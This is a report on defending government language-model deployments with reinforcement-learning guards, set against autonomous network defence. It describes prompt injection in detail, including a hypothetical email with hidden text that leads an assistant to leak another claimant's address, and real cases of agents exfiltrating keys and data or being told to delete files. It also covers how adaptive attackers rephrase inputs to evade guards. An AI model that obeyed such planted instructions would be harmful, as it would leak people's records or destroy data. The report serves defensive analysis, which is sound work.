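# Reinforcement-learning agents as a defence for large language models in government networks

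## Language models in government networks, the attacks on them, and the learning methods used in defence

A large language model is a neural network that takes text, such as a question, document or conversation, and produces words likely to follow. When connected to email, files and other software, the model becomes an agent that can also search records or send messages. Government offices now use both forms on networks that hold personnel files, benefit claims and other sensitive material. Because these models act on text, anyone who can add text to a model's input may be able to steer it, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection.

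Researchers and companies have proposed reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and reward, as part of the defence. They hope that a system trained this way will catch attacks that hand-written filters miss, and that its operators can retrain it as the attacks change. Nobody appears to have published a field trial of such a system guarding a language model on a live government network. The evidence comes from simulated networks, from agent benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with attacks mixed in) and from companies' reports on their own products. Below, *protected model* means the deployed language model, or the agent built on it, that a defence is meant to protect.

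### Government use

*The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025), from the National Association of State Chief Information Officers, is the source of the most widely repeated figure for the American states. Of the 51 state and territorial chief information officers surveyed, 82% said employees in their organisations used generative AI tools in daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. The question covered only the technology offices these officers run, so the figure is not the share of all state employees who use the tools. Most of the uses they described were internal, such as summarising contracts and legislation, writing code and analysing security events, but states were also starting to offer the public chatbots for licensing, permits, unemployment and benefits inquiries.

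NASCIO (2026) lists unauthorised "shadow" use of AI by employees among the obstacles states face, alongside security and privacy concerns. In the association's 2026 survey, 78% of chief information officers had an AI governance framework, up from 65% the year before, according to StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026), but in a separate survey of state AI officers, only a little over half could enforce compliance with statewide AI policies. Deployments are growing at the same time. *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance* (Sofi, 2026) describes New York's decision in April 2026 to extend an assistant built on Google's Gemini from a pilot of 1,200 people to a workforce of more than 100,000. Pilot users had used it to draft memos, summarise documents and process agency work.

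The military reports far larger numbers. In December 2025, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) opened a platform called GenAI.mil with a government version of Gemini. *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (Department of War, 2025) states that the platform's tools are certified for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, and that Gemini could retrieve documents and check its answers against Google Search. Both features bring in text that the user did not write. *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, also from the Department of War, reports that the platform passed one million unique users within two months. In June 2026, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) put the total above 1.6 million and said personnel had deployed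 hundreds of thousands of AI agents. By the end of August, when versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million. These totals include everyone who has ever used the platform, so they are a poor measure of daily use.

Figures for civilian federal agencies are less reliable. *Google Public Sector Survey Highlights AI Usage, Barriers Across Federal Agencies* (Jamison, 2026) reports that close to 90% of 250 federal IT leaders and influencers, civilian and military together, had adopted AI or intended to, and that 54% used it to automate document and data processing. The first figure combines adoption with intention, neither figure separates language models from other kinds of AI, and Google, which released the survey, sells AI products. A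 vendor also commissioned the survey behind MeriTalk's *Survey Finds AI Governance Gaps Across Federal, State, and Local Governments*, in which 58% of federal respondents reported an increase in AI-related security incidents over the previous year. This is weak evidence about prompt injection because the category is broad and the earlier number of incidents is unknown.

### Why a model confuses data with instructions

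Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A program that looks up a customer in a database, for example, can send the command and the customer's name separately, so that nothing typed into the name field runs as a command. A language model receives commands and data together as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and it computes the next token from the whole sequence.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how trusted and untrusted text enter an agent's context. The operator supplies standing instructions, called the system prompt, and the user adds a request. The agent may then fetch documents from a database before the model writes a tool call, such as a search or an outgoing email. Software executes the call and adds the result to the same context, which the model uses to write the next call. The system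 prompt and the user's request are more or less trusted, but tool results are not, because outsiders can write the web pages and emails that the tools return. Only textual markers separate these parts of the context.

Those markers are also tokens. Training can make a model more likely to follow the text in the operator's section and ignore commands elsewhere, but it does not guarantee this. A model uses a mechanism called attention to weigh each part of its input. Wang and colleagues describe the failure as a competition for attention, in which hostile text can draw weight away from the system prompt.

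A flat ban on acting on retrieved text would fix this, but it would also block many legitimate tasks that require following a document's instructions, such as filling in a form according to its guidance notes or applying a configuration file. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks and found that existing defences and benchmarks largely overlook them.

### One email in a benefits office

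In a hypothetical case, a county benefits office gives its caseworkers an email assistant that can read the inbox, search claimants' records and send replies. A caseworker tells it to answer the morning's messages. One looks like an ordinary question about a late payment, but it has a hidden paragraph below the signature, in text the same colour as the background. The paragraph contains instructions for the assistant to look up a different claimant and include that person's address in the reply. Software extracts the text of the message without its colour, so the assistant processes the hidden paragraph along with the rest. It looks up the other claimant, answers the question about the payment, adds the address and sends the reply.

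This is *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The attacker never logged in to anything, and the caseworker did nothing wrong. *Direct prompt injection* would require access to the model's input box. If the office ran a public chatbot, for instance, a visitor might type text intended to override the office's instructions to it.

The disclosure of the address is *data leakage*, which is distinct from the injection that caused it. Leakage can occur without an attacker, as when two claimants share a name and the assistant pastes in the wrong record. An injection can also do damage without leaking anything, for example by getting the assistant to delete a claimant's messages. *Misuse* is a third problem, as when the caseworker asks the assistant for a former partner's address. The caseworker's login permits the search, and only the office's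 usage rules forbid it. A filter that looks for injected instructions will miss this request because it doesn't try to override anything.

Researchers have studied some of these problems more than others. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 17 concern direct injection and 20 indirect. Thirty cover attacks meant to hijack what the model does or concludes, and only four cover attacks on confidentiality, though a benefits office might put confidentiality first. The gap in coverage is smaller than these counts suggest, because attackers increasingly steal data by hijacking an agent that has access to it.

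In March 2026, the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit that shares threat information with state and local bodies, rated prompt injection as "likely an increasing threat" to state, local, tribal and territorial governments (*Prompt Injections*, 2026). It gave three reasons: these governments have adopted generative AI widely, the tools are susceptible, and attackers intend to target them. Citing public reporting, the centre added that attackers are already testing injections to steal information, gain access to networks and keep that access. The assessment is not based on a count of government victims.

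The report's cases come from elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* recounts four of them:

- In a demonstration, a coding assistant processed instructions hidden in a documentation page and sent code and access keys to an outside address that its default settings allowed.
- In July 2025 an update to Amazon's Q coding extension carried a prompt directing the agent to delete files and cloud data. Amazon issued a patch two days later.
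- Instructions planted in shared documents or calendar entries caused Google's Gemini Enterprise to send data out when a search retrieved them. Google later changed the product's design.
- The Morris II worm, a proof of concept, entered an email assistant's database through one malicious message. The assistant then generated further emails that carried the same prompt along with sensitive information.

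Morris II most closely resembles the invented benefits-office case, except that the attack continues beyond the original email. The Gemini case is directly relevant to government despite its commercial setting, because CDAO chose Gemini Enterprise as the first platform for its search service, which covers more than 50,000 defence policy documents. The centre mainly favours conventional controls, such as limiting access and requiring human approval for risky actions. From its reading of the research, it concludes that training the model helps but does not give enough protection by itself.

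### Reinforcement learning

Suppose the office now installs a *gateway agent*, which stands in front of the assistant and decides what to do with each incoming request. Reinforcement learning describes its job in four terms. The *state*, s, is what the agent has to go on: the message, its sender, the records the assistant has asked to open, the session so far. The *action*, a, is one of four moves: allow the request, clean it by removing a suspicious passage, block it, or refer it to a person. The *reward*, r, is a number that follows the action. The *policy*, written π(a|s), is the learned rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total

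R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that come later. The total matters more than any single reward because an email allowed today can contaminate a database that the assistant consults next week.

Much of the judgement in such a system is implicit in its reward. Suppose the agent can only block or allow a message, and the designer sets a penalty of 1 point for blocking a harmless message and 20 for allowing an attack. If the probability of an attack is p, the expected penalty is 1 − p for blocking and 20p for allowing, so blocking is better whenever p exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Reducing the penalty for a missed attack to 5 points raises the threshold to 1/6, or about 17%. Both thresholds follow from the penalties, without the designer setting them explicitly. If the designer rewards blocked attacks but sets no penalty for blocking harmless messages, the agent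 will learn to block everything.

Rewards are also hard to obtain in live use. An office may learn of a leaked address months later, or never, and it can hardly let an untrained agent experiment on claimants. Designers therefore train the agent on labelled examples or in simulation, and what it learns applies to real traffic only to the extent that the examples or simulation resemble it.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI published in 2017, is a standard way to adjust an agent's policy. The algorithm runs the current policy, records what happened, and estimates for each action an *advantage* A, which is how much better things turned out than expected. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected outcome. PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Because a large change based on a small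 batch of experience can ruin a working policy, PPO tracks the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A). The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is commonly 0.2. If the gateway agent blocked an email with probability 0.5 and blocking proved right, raising that probability to 0.6 increases the objective, but raising it further in the same update adds nothing.

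Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which a team at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, dispenses with the critic. For a language model the critic may be as large as the model itself, so the saving is considerable. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each, and measures each against its group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose a model judges the benefits email four times, and only the fourth answer correctly identifies an attack. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a population standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. Training then makes the correct answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable. PPO's clip still applies, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

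When all four answers earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero, so the group provides nothing to learn from. An attacker trained by GRPO that never beats a strong defence has no successes to build on, and its failure may reflect its training as much as the strength of the defence.

### Four places where learning can enter

The benefits office could use a reinforcement-learning agent to defend the network around the assistant. The agent would watch machines and connections and, for example, isolate a computer that behaves oddly. Autonomous network defence of this kind has the longest record of the four, but it deals with the consequences of a hijacked assistant and does not assess the email.

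A *guard model* is a separate model that judges what goes into the protected model or what comes out. Reinforcement learning can reward it for correct verdicts, as in the GRPO example. The gateway agent extends this by choosing among actions instead of only giving a verdict. Guard models are practical for governments that rent their models, because an agency can put one in front of Gemini or ChatGPT without touching the model's internals.

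Only those who control the protected model's weights can change its training. A developer with that control might reward the assistant for answering the question about the late payment while ignoring the hidden paragraph. *Adversarial training* means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. The method is limited by the attacks available for training, because a model trained on one style of injection may fail against another.

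That is one reason to build a *trained attacker*, a model rewarded when the protected model carries out the attacker's goal. Developers can use it to test a defence or to produce new material for adversarial training. Wang and colleagues describe existing attack methods, including reinforcement learning, that treat injection as a search for the highest reward. These methods don't need access to the target model's internals, and their injections can transfer from one model to another.

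### Measuring a defence

Three measures recur in this literature. *Attack success rate* is the share of attacked runs in which the assistant carries out the attacker's goal. If it sends the wrong address in 30 of 200 attacked runs, the rate is 15%. *Utility* is the share of legitimate tasks completed. Researchers measure it with and without an attack, because a defence may stop the leak but leave the question about the late payment unanswered. *False positive rate* is the share of harmless requests that a defence flags.

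None of these measures means much alone. An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but also a utility of zero. A low false positive rate can also mislead, because attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 messages are attacks, a guard that catches nine of them with a false positive rate of 1% also flags about 100 harmless messages, so more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. A caseworker who has to review the alarms may soon stop checking them closely.

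Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on their benchmark of context-dependent tasks, and none combined trustworthiness, high utility and low delay. Some defences that control an agent's actions cost up to three times as much as the baseline, or refused so early that the agent became useless for complex work. Text filters cost little, but sophisticated attacks got past them. Several defences had performed better on earlier benchmarks, where the user's request specifies the whole task and a defence can therefore discard whatever the agent reads without hurting performance.

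The choice of attacks can distort results even more than the choice of tasks. A *static attack* is written in advance and never changed in response to the defence. An *adaptive attack* either starts from knowledge of the defence or changes after the attacker has seen how the defence responds. Testing against a fixed list of static attacks gives an average result over that list, but a real attacker needs only one message that works.

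If a defence stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because a defence that reliably stops one kind of message will also stop near copies of it. But an adaptive attacker changes the message after a failure, using each response to learn where the defence is weak. A guard that learned to recognise the phrasing of earlier attacks leaves an obvious opening for an attacker who rephrases them.

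Of the 37 attack papers in the survey by Wang and colleagues, 14 use automated optimisation to find attacks that work, but defences and benchmarks still rely mainly on hand-written templates. Wang and colleagues call the result a "false sense of security".

An attacker who writes to a benefits office from outside sees very little, perhaps only a reply or silence, so he has little to adapt to. This limits him less when the office runs a version of a commercial model, because he can probably test attacks on the public version for as long as he likes and send only those that worked.

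## Learning agents that defend government computer networks

Defence and intelligence researchers took up reinforcement learning because human defenders often respond too slowly. On the eve of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, attackers released HermeticWiper, malware that deletes software a computer needs to start. Engineers worked out how to recognise it within hours, but it was still disabling computers in Ukraine at least a month later. A joint report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Britain's Alan Turing Institute cites the case. Most work on AI for security had gone into detecting intrusions, which left people to choose the response. *Autonomous cyber defence* means software that both detects intrusions and responds to them without waiting for instructions.

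In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest in which computers hacked one another and defended themselves without human help. Hardly any competitor used machine learning. A NATO workshop in 2017 and an article in a US National Security Agency journal in 2018 helped define the concept of a learning agent that defends a network. Government research bodies in the United States, Australia, Britain and Canada then built training environments called gyms. A gym takes an action from the agent, works out its effect on a simulated network, and returns a reward and a new observation.

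### CybORG and the CAGE challenges

Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group released the best-known of these gyms, CybORG, in 2021. It is the basis of the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second, CAGE 2, in which an agent defends a factory's network of 13 machines. One subnet holds users' computers, another the servers that support them, and a third the operational server that keeps the factory running.

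Each episode starts with the attacker already in full administrative control (root access) of one user's computer. The defender cannot evict it from that machine. To spread, the attacker has to find other machines, identify the services they run, exploit a weakness in one and then raise its access to root. Once it has root on the operational server, it can disrupt the factory.

The defender never sees the attacker's position directly. It receives 62 values that describe the machines as clean or infected to some degree, and in each time step it picks one action:

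- *Monitor* sweeps the whole network, and *Analyse* examines one machine closely.
- *Decoy* sets up one of eight kinds of fake service to slow the attacker down.
- *Remove* evicts an attacker that has broken into a machine but has not yet gained root.
- *Restore* returns a machine to a clean state even after the attacker has root, at a cost.
- *Sleep* does nothing.

Eleven of these actions, counting each decoy separately, need a target machine. With 13 machines, that makes 143 choices, and Monitor and Sleep bring the total to 145.

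The reward in each step is

R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − c − 10d

where h is the number of ordinary computers on which the attacker has root and s is the number of servers. The term c is 1 if the defender used Restore, and d is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. The best possible score is zero. Restoring a server costs 1 point and saves 1 point for every step the attacker would have held it, so it pays for itself almost at once. Restoring a user's computer saves only 0.1 a step and takes ten steps to pay off, unless it also stops the attacker from reaching a server.

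The attackers are short programs that follow fixed rules. B-line is given the network's layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts without the layout, so it tries to take over every machine in one subnet before moving to the next. A third program does nothing, to test whether the defender leaves a healthy network alone. The organisers ran 1,000 episodes for each attacker at each of three episode lengths, the longest being 100 steps.

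Of the 16 entries that Kiely and colleagues could evaluate, hierarchical agents did best. These agents have several policies, each trained against a particular attacker, and a selector that identifies the attacker and switches to the matching policy. One averaged about −13.8 against B-line and −16.6 against Meander over 100 steps, while an entry with a single PPO policy averaged about −17.2 and −22.9. Since an agent loses 10 points for each disruption, the hierarchical agent allowed fewer than two per episode on average. But its design depends on knowing the possible attackers in advance. CSET found that the competition's winner used separate neural networks for the two active attackers and considered only 36 of the available actions. Its networks had 20,938 parameters (adjustable values) in total, compared with 8.2 million in AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players.

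CAGE 4 more closely resembles a working organisation. Five defenders share the network (*Multi-Agent Actor-Critics in Autonomous Cyber Defense*, 2024), and the attacker always keeps a foothold in a contractor's part of it. Simulated users occasionally fall for phishing emails and let the attacker in. According to *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), the defenders lose points whenever those users cannot reach the services they need, whether an attack or a defensive action caused the outage.

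### Scans, countermeasures and advice from a language model

The Army Cyber Institute at West Point tried a narrower task, detecting the scans an intruder uses to map a network. *Autonomous Cyber Warfare Agents* (Bierbrauer, Schabinger and colleagues, 2023) used an emulated network, which runs real operating systems on virtual machines, whereas a simulation like CybORG's only calculates what machines would do. The network had six desktop machines in three subnets. An intruder in one subnet launched a scan every eight seconds while the network also carried generated emails and file transfers.

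A separate neural network scored how unusual each packet's header was (the part that carries addresses and other delivery details). The learning agent used this score to decide whether to declare the packet malicious, declare it harmless or investigate the machine that sent it. The agent earned 2.5 points for a correct verdict and lost 15 for a wrong one. For a careful investigation, it earned 5 points minus a penalty for the time taken.

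The researchers trained the agent offline on data containing 15,000 scans. The policy it learned was close to treating anomaly scores below 4 as harmless, treating scores above 7.5 as malicious, and investigating anything in between. The agent made no errors in hours of testing, but the researchers published no error rates and tested only one scanning tool. The anomaly score, which did not come from reinforcement learning, probably accounts for most of the agent's success.

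After an attack is detected, a defender still has to choose a response. *Cyber Threat Mitigation with Knowledge-Infused Reinforcement Learning and LLM-Guided Policies*, by Towhid, Iqbal and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council, the University of Regina and the country's defence research agency, describes a learning agent that makes this choice. The study used a public dataset of labelled network traffic. A detector predicts the type of traffic, and the agent uses that prediction and the detector's past accuracy to pick one of 14 countermeasures or take no action. Three commercial language models helped rank five suitable countermeasures for each type of attack. The agent earned 5 points for choosing the top-ranked countermeasure, down to 1 for the fifth, and lost 5 for any other choice.

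In the guided version, a smaller language model received a record of past rewards and suggested a countermeasure. The researchers first trained the agent to imitate these suggestions, then penalised it for straying from them during reinforcement learning. The agent's average test reward was 4.91, against 1.13 for plain PPO. Towhid and colleagues call this an improvement of more than 75%, apparently by dividing the 3.78-point gain by the 5-point maximum. The figure does not mean the agent made 75% more correct choices.

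The size of the gain is also uncertain. Plain PPO's published scores for the eight traffic types have a simple average of about 1.75, or about −3.1 when weighted by the amount of each type in the test. Neither matches the reported 1.13, although the guided agent scores higher than plain PPO on both calculations. Much of its advantage came from harmless traffic, on which plain PPO took unnecessary action every time. When the detector was wrong, plain PPO chose the right countermeasure more often than the guided agent. The dataset was a recording, so no countermeasure was tested against a live attack, and the reward measured agreement with the language models' rankings.

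The guided agent took about 0.88 seconds per decision, compared with 1.7 milliseconds for plain PPO, mostly because it had to wait for the language model. In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) avoided this delay by using a language model only during training. At intervals, their system prompted the model with descriptions of situations in which the attacker had just spread, to have it recommend an action for each affected machine. When PPO's choice matched the recommendation, it received a bonus of up to 0.01 points.

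| Challenge and attacker | Plain PPO, final reward | PPO with advice, final reward |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-line | −25.9 | −22.3 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | −27.7 | −9.7 |
| CAGE 2, B-line | −21.5 | −17.9 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | −30.4 | −28.6 |

On CAGE 2, the advice mainly made learning faster. After 100,000 training steps against Meander, the advised agent scored −98.8 and plain PPO scored −139.9, but by 300,000 steps the gap was less than 2 points. The final CAGE 2 scores are worse than those of the hierarchical competition entry, though the comparison is rough because Martinez and colleagues tested on only 20 episodes. They also tailored the language model's instructions to the attacker the agent faced, and a real defender would not know which attacker that was.

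### From a simulator to a live network

CSET's report, whose list of training environments ends in 2023, concluded that nobody had put an autonomous cyber defence system into operational use and that this was still years away. Agents were so specialised that a new attack tactic or a small change in the simulated network could make them fail. Researchers have since made progress on some of these problems, mostly in emulated networks.

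*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) divides the gap between simulation and reality into two parts: how faithfully the environment reproduces the machines, users and attackers, and how well its designers have modelled the defender's task. CybORG falls short on the second part because it lacks many of the actions available to human defenders, as *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) points out.

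Agents can also learn from a simulator's quirks. At West Point, the scan packets initially had lengths that never occurred in the background traffic, so a person could pick them out by eye. The researchers randomised the lengths to check that the agent wasn't relying on this clue. Programming errors carry a similar risk. The project behind *CybORG++* (2024), with funding from Britain's defence laboratory, released a debugged version of CAGE 2.

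Du and Kiekintveld (2026), in *FOE-Dreamer*, cite an early CybORG result in which policies trained in simulation succeeded only 66% of the time on the matching emulator. They trained their defender without a simulator, in an emulated office network of eight machines with real services and vulnerabilities but scripted users and attackers. The agent learned a model of how the network responds to its actions and did most of its practice inside that model. After three days, its average score was −48 against a cautious attacker that withdrew at any sign of a trap and −38 against a bolder one. The better of two standard learning methods scored −102 and −76, and a set of hand-written rules scored −138 and −88.

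Even this efficient method would be hard to use on a live government network. Eight copies of the test network ran in parallel, enough to stage about 4,000 eight-minute intrusions in three days. During training, the system also received a record of what the attacker had done, which a real intruder would not supply.

Many agent designs require retraining when a laptop is added to the computer network, because each input and output of the agent's neural network corresponds to a particular machine. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) instead represent the computer network as typed objects and the relations between them, a format that can grow or shrink without retraining. They trained agents in simulation and tested them on 37 virtual machines at a Swedish defence research facility, against an automated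 attacker that ran for two hours. The agents could shut machines down or cut them off from other subnets.

One learning agent consistently kept the combined harm from attack and disruption lower than a hand-written policy, which stopped the attacker but acted on every alert. Five people experienced in reading security logs kept the harm lower still, because they were better at dismissing false alarms. This is probably the most useful comparison so far for an agency deciding whether to let software shut down its machines, although it covers only one network and five people.

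Researchers have made less progress on the choice of attackers. CAGE 2 has two active attackers, as does Du and Kiekintveld's test. Neither includes attackers that learn from the defender's behaviour or attacks on the defender's own learning system. Other researchers train defenders against attackers that evolve, partly to fill this gap.

### Why a network defender misses a prompt injection

Suppose the county benefits office had one of these agents on its network when the email with the hidden paragraph arrived. The mail server would accept the message, the assistant would search the claimants' records under its own login, and a reply would go out, as happens many times on an ordinary day. Nobody would have scanned the network or gained root access, so CAGE 2's reward formula would record no loss, even though the reply contained another claimant's address.

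The other agents have the same limitation. The West Point detector works from packet headers, and the Canadian agent receives a traffic category and statistics about the detector, so neither receives the wording of an email. Du and Kiekintveld explicitly exclude insiders whose actions look the same as authorised use. A hijacked assistant behaves much like such an insider, because the attacker changes what it does with its legitimate access.

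The available actions are a poor fit too. Isolating the assistant's server would stop the leak, but no caseworker could then use the assistant. Rebooting it would leave the email in the inbox, where the assistant could process it again. A network agent might still limit the damage if the hijacked assistant contacted an unfamiliar server or copied thousands of records, because that activity would show up in network traffic. To stop a single misdirected reply, a defender needs access to the email's text, the caseworker's request and the action the assistant is about to take. Proposals for gateway agents start from that requirement.

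## Proposals for guarding a government language model

Two recent proposals come close to a gateway agent. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) sets out a seven-layer defence for chatbots that answer citizens' questions about benefits, taxes and licences. *SecureGov-Agent* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, puts a supervising agent in charge of a team of language-model agents. "Gov" stands for governance, and the paper's tests involve no government body. Neither defence uses reinforcement learning, and the evidence for them comes from a simulation and adapted benchmarks.

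### CivicShield

Patil is mainly concerned with *multi-turn attacks*, in which a user spreads a forbidden request over many messages that look harmless one at a time. The seven layers are:

1. Access control gives each session a token that lists the databases and tools it may use. Nothing said in the conversation can extend the list.
2. An input filter decodes disguised text and checks it against known attack phrases.
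3. A "semantic firewall" compares the meaning of each message with sample attacks and sample government questions.
4. A conversation tracker keeps a running risk score and a trust level.
5. An anomaly detector looks for conversations that differ statistically from normal ones.
6. Several models from different suppliers check the answers to high-risk requests.
7. Human staff review or take over the cases that the software cannot settle.

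Very little of this system learns. The firewall uses an off-the-shelf model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and 15 sample sentences define each category. The tracker follows fixed rules. In the simulation, a harmless message raises a user's trust level by half a point, up to 4, and a sign of manipulation lowers it by 2, so a user needs four harmless messages to make up for one suspicious one.

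Only the anomaly detector is meant to adapt once deployed. After confirming a new kind of attack, it would generate detectors for that kind, much as an immune system does. Patil marks this adaptive learning as proposed, and the simulation uses a fixed statistical test instead. Reinforcement learning appears only on the attacker's side, as one of eight families of multi-turn attack. That example is doubtful, because the tool Patil cites for it, AutoAdv, appears in the reference list as a "training-free" framework.

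The simulation covered layers 2 to 5 and ran 1,436 scenarios, of which 716 were attacks. The software blocked 29.3% of the attacks. It flagged another 43.6%, which means that the request still goes to the chatbot but layers 6 and 7 give it extra scrutiny. The other 27.1% passed unnoticed. Results varied widely with the source of the attacks:

| Attack scenarios | Number | Flagged or blocked | Blocked |
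|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation, written for the study | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| Slow change of topic, written for the study | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Direct injection, written for the study | 40 | 90% | 60% |
| HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests | 416 | 71.2% | 16.8% |
| JailbreakBench, another public set | 100 | 47.0% | 2.0% |

The perfect scores come from 70 conversations that Patil generated. Where Patil could compare his own attacks with a public benchmark of the same kind, his were easier to catch, by 5 percentage points on HarmBench and 23 on JailbreakBench. The firewall's sample attacks also concern hacking, so the software caught all ten JailbreakBench requests about malware but only two of the ten about harassment.

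None of the attack categories is specifically for poisoned documents or misused tools, so the simulation provides no direct evidence about the benefits-office email. It also left out the access-control layer, which might well have stopped that attack. A token limited to the records of the claimant who wrote in would have kept the assistant out of anyone else's file, whatever the hidden paragraph contained.

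Patil reports an effective false positive rate of 2.9%, or 21 of 720 harmless scenarios. All 21 were among the 150 multi-turn conversations about government services, where the rate was 14%. The overall rate is lower because most of the sample was single-message tests, which produced no false positives. Patil deliberately put security-related vocabulary into 40% of the multi-turn conversations, so the rate might be lower in ordinary traffic. However, the anomaly detector flagged 10.7% of the 150 conversations even though Patil had calibrated it on them, which would normally make the rate lower. The 14% figure is more relevant for a service whose users often need several messages to explain a problem.

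Patil also gave 30 of the attacks that passed unnoticed to TinyLlama, a very small language model, which complied with 26. Patil estimates from this that the overall attack success rate is 23.5% and calls that figure an upper bound. However, the calculation treats every flagged request as stopped, though flagged requests still reach the chatbot. The true rate depends on layers 6 and 7, which nobody has tested. If they caught none of the flagged requests and the chatbot complied at the same rate, about 61% of the attacks would succeed.

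### SecureGov-Agent

The supervising agent in *SecureGov-Agent* intercepts every message that passes between the other agents and every call they make to a tool. It gives each message three scores between 0 and 1, for suspicious content (C), exposure of private data (P) and unusual behaviour by the sender (B), and combines them:

R = 0.35C + 0.40P + 0.25B

A message with R below 0.3 goes through. From 0.3 a second language model checks it, from 0.6 it waits for a person to review it, and from 0.8 the agent blocks it. This is close to the gateway agent's choice among allowing, referring and blocking, but the designers set the thresholds in advance.

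Suppose the benefits office's assistant drafts the reply containing the other claimant's address, and the agent gives it a privacy score of 1 and zeros elsewhere. With these weights, R is 0.40, which is high enough for a second model to check the draft but not for a person to see it. If the content score were also 1, R would be 0.75, still too low to block the draft. An office that cares most about data leakage would need different weights or a separate rule based on the privacy score alone.

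Part of the scoring is learned through supervised adversarial training. The agent trains on labelled attacks, with an added penalty for false positives. The attacks come from templates, a language model and altered versions of known examples. The share of attacks that were blocked fell by 8.7 percentage points without this training and by 16.2 without the content score.

With the full system in place, 17.8% of attacks succeeded and private data leaked in 6.8% of scenarios. The agents completed 89.7% of legitimate tasks, with 15.3% more delay. One of the three test settings used a benchmark of patient records. The researchers adapted the other two from existing sources, presenting a simulated shopping site as financial advice and a web-browsing dataset as corporate document processing. Neither closely resembles work with sensitive records. The attacks were static, drawn from existing benchmarks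 and custom scenarios, so the 17.8% success rate is weak evidence of how the system would perform against an attacker who studies the scoring rule.

A short search of news reports and research preprints in October 2026 found no field trial of a learning defence on a government language model. The search may have missed one, or an agency may not have made it public. Commercial filters may come closest. Patil's comparison of products, based on papers and vendors' documents up to mid-2025, lists a Microsoft Azure filter that is authorised for US government cloud regions and has detection models that evolve. Governments can therefore buy a product with some form of learning, but the listing does not measure how well that learning works on government traffic.

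### The gateway's decision

Neither proposal trains an agent to choose its responses. The state of an agent that learned to do so would include the message, the session so far, the user's role, the sensitivity of the records involved, and the tool that the protected model is about to use. For the benefits-office email, the last three would be a caseworker's login, a claimant's address, and a search of the records followed by a reply.

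The agent does not observe whether anyone is attacking. A caseworker who opens two claimants' files in one session might have a good reason, for example that the claimants are married. Decision theorists call this a *partially observable* problem, because the agent can only estimate some facts about the true state. We can summarize its estimate as p, the probability that the current request is part of an attack.

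Existing guards already use most of the possible actions. *PromptArmor* (2025) cleans the input by having a language model look for injected instructions and remove them before the protected model processes the rest. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) decides whether to execute each proposed action, ask a person or refuse. *DreamGuard* (2026) can pass, hold or block an action, and it will hold one because risk has built up over the interaction, even if the latest step looks minor. A gateway agent could learn to make such choices by reinforcement learning, but a designer can provide the same options without it, since the guard in *SAFETY SENTRY* learned from labelled examples alone.

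Some decisions should follow fixed rules rather than a probability. For example, whether a refund is permitted may depend on who authorised it and whether the system has already paid it. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each proposed action against formal rules, using trusted evidence about the state of the system, and allows only actions that comply. If the office forbids caseworkers to open their relatives' files, and its records show who those relatives are, a fixed rule can enforce this without training. The gateway agent would then judge requests that the rules permit but an attacker may have prompted.

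### Setting the thresholds

Suppose the office puts the cost of a missed attack at 1,000, of blocking a harmless request at 10, and of a review by a member of staff at 2, and suppose for now that reviewers never make mistakes. The expected costs are:

- allow: 1,000p
- block: 10(1 − p)
- refer: 2

The agent should allow a request when p is below 2/1,000, or 0.002, because allowing then has a lower expected loss than referring. It should block when p is above 0.8, because the expected loss from blocking, 10(1 − p), is then less than the 2 for referring. It should refer everything in between. Without reviewers, it would have to block anything above about 0.01. Referral mostly benefits harmless requests that look odd.

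The width of the middle range depends heavily on how accurate the reviewers are assumed to be. In one calculation, Patil assumes that 5% of attacks get past them, which makes the expected loss from referring 2 + 50p. The threshold for allowing hardly moves, but the agent should now block when the probability of an attack exceeds about 13%, instead of 80%, because a referred attack may succeed. An office therefore has to measure its reviewers' accuracy as well as its software's to know when the software may refuse a citizen outright.

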